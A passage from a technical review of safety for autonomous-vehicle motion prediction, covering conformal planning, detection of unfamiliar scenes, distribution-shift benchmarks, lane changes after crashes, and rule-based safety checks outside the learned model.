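where $\kappa$ limits how much the pedestrian's movement can change when the planner changes the radius. With an old radius of 2 m, $q=1$ m and $\kappa=0.25$, the smallest valid radius is 1.2 m, because the margin is $0.25\times0.8=0.2$ m. In the simulation, this rule kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank to a stable value.

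Binny and Dixit instead repeat the calibration with data collected under each new controller until the radius stops changing. They prove that this happens if the combined response of the planner and the other agents is weak enough. In simulations with two or three agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal planners.

Both methods are easier to apply in a simulator than on a road. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ran the same encounter 1,000 times before each update, and their formula for the new radius requires $\kappa$ to be below 1. But real drivers can respond abruptly. If a slightly lower speed makes an oncoming driver go instead of yield, that driver's trajectory changes by many metres, and no small $\kappa$ is valid.

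### Scenes unlike the training data

Checking for low likelihood under a generative model can fail to identify an unfamiliar scene, because a point can have a very high density and still look nothing like the data. This can happen even with a simple distribution. In a standard normal distribution with 512 components, the size of GenAD's latent vector, the density is highest where every component is zero. The log-density at that point is about 256 nats above that of a typical draw, yet typical draws lie about 22.6 units away and practically never come near it.

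In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found this problem in image models, including variational autoencoders. Models trained on photographs of objects such as dogs and lorries gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of such objects.

Detecting unfamiliar traffic is also difficult. The *Shifts* (2021) dataset tests motion predictors under real changes in conditions, including cities and weather absent from the training data. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) lists 50.9% to 51.8% for a flow-based model, which can compute exact densities. This is only indirect evidence about likelihood, since a warning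 score can combine densities in various ways.

Their own detector reached 71.0%. It hides the second half of a vehicle's observed path, forecasts it from the first half, and measures the size of the resulting loss's gradient with respect to the network's internal values. The loss alone gave only 51.0%, so an unfamiliar scene is not necessarily hard to forecast. A score of 71% is still too low for a reliable alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar scenes would catch only about 19% of unfamiliar ones.

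How much a model's performance drops depends on what has changed. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) tested planners that had learned to drive in a single simulated town. One that used lidar succeeded in 66% of runs on one set of new tasks and 5% on another. A planner that received the simulator's exact state succeeded in 3% of runs on the first set and 65% on the second.

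In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) created such changes within the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They ranked about 45,000 scenes by relevance to safety, trained and validated five predictors on the lowest 85%, and tested them on the rest. The mean miss rate, the share of scenes in which no forecast came close to the actual path, rose by only 2%. The share in which a forecast came within 0.25 m of another road user's recorded path rose by 26%, from 4.9% to 6.0%. Both rates barely changed with a random split. The experiment doesn't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, so part of the increase may come from the held-out scenes being more crowded or difficult.

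Greater accuracy did little to keep forecasts from coming too close to other road users. Wayformer, the most accurate predictor in the held-out scenes, had a best-of-six final error of 2.4 m, compared with 11.3 m for a simple network that received neither the map nor the other vehicles. But Wayformer's forecasts came too close to another road user in 6.6% of scenes, compared with 5.3% for the simple network.

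### Lane changes after a crash

Ordinary recordings rarely contain the traffic that follows a crash. For *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) flew drones over a busy merging section in Nanjing on weekday mornings for a year. In more than 200 hours of video, they recorded 50 crashes and 1,374 lane changes by drivers who had to get past them.

| | After a crash | Mandatory | Discretionary |
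|---|---|---|---|
| At least one following driver refused to yield (%) | 79.4 | 28.6 | 21.7 |
| Average duration (s) | 18.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Average initial speed (m/s) | 1.33 | 4.65 | 3.56 |
| Less than 2 s from a collision at some point (%) | 41 | 16 | 9 |

The last row assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and heading. A model calibrated on ordinary mandatory lane changes would predict that the first following driver yields about 71% of the time. After a crash, the driver yielded in only about 21% of cases. A good model might infer some of the difference from the slow traffic, but the study did not test this, because all its models were trained on lane changes after crashes.

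Chen and colleagues built a CVAE with a transformer decoder and added a module that predicts whether the following driver will yield. At five seconds, the module reduced the average error over 20 samples from 0.84 m to 0.71 m. It also reduced, from 5.1% to 1.9%, the share of cases in which at least one of the 20 predicted paths ran into another vehicle's recorded path although no crash occurred.

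These false crashes limit what extra sampling can achieve. If 5.1% of cases contain a crash among 20 samples, at least 0.25% of all samples must crash. At that rate, the 2,995 draws needed to find a one-in-1,000 event would contain, on average, more than seven false crashes and three occurrences of the real event.

The complete model transferred fairly well. Its average error at five seconds rose by 7% at another site in Nanjing and by 10% in Chongqing. These results are stronger evidence than the main test, which used a random split of the Nanjing lane changes, so drivers passing the same crash could appear in both the training and the test data. But both new sites supplied the same kind of event, and a model trained on crashes may still fail in other situations that its data lack.

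### Checks outside the model

Since the model can be wrong without warning, engineers can add a separate check between the planner and the controls. In Li and colleagues' design, the check calculates $P_c$ for each candidate plan and chooses the acceptable plan closest to the planner's choice. It has no learned parameters, and engineers can trace each intervention to the road user or obstacle that caused it. On 85 simulated routes, it raised the planner's driving score from 57.6 to 62.9 using the car's own detections, and to 70.7 with detections from roadside sensors.

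The check can only use what the sensors and the predictor supply. In 72 difficult scenarios, the researchers removed pedestrians from the ego vehicle's own detections. The planner alone collided in 50 of them, and the version with the check and roadside sensors collided in 19. That version still collided in 17 when the ego vehicle could detect the pedestrians itself. As a partial safeguard against bad forecasts, the check also allows for the possibility that each walking pedestrian will continue at the same velocity.

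*Set-based verification* uses no learned forecasts. The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) calculates every position other road users could reach under stated assumptions. The car starts with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. It follows a new plan only if the plan avoids all the reachable positions and leaves another fail-safe manoeuvre available. Otherwise, it uses the manoeuvre already verified. With the study's assumed braking of 4 m/s² and a clear view of 20 m, a car would have to stay below $\sqrt{2\times4\times20}\approx12.6$ m/s to stop within the visible distance, even if it braked immediately.

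This gives a guarantee only while the assumptions hold. Ice can make the braking figure wrong, and a missed detection leaves a road user out of the calculation. Rules that assume everyone stops at red lights give no guarantee against a driver who runs one, but allowing for red-light running at every junction may force the car to stop at green lights too. Braking is also not always the safe response, as Zhao and Soatto's tests with the walking pedestrian showed.

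A strict check can also leave the car with no acceptable manoeuvre. *Predictive Semantic Safety* notes that correct coverage does not imply that the robot has a feasible response. At the Nanjing merge, 41% of the lane changes after crashes came within two seconds of a collision. The drivers completed these lane changes, but a check that required a two-second margin throughout would have rejected all of them and might have kept the car waiting behind the wreck.
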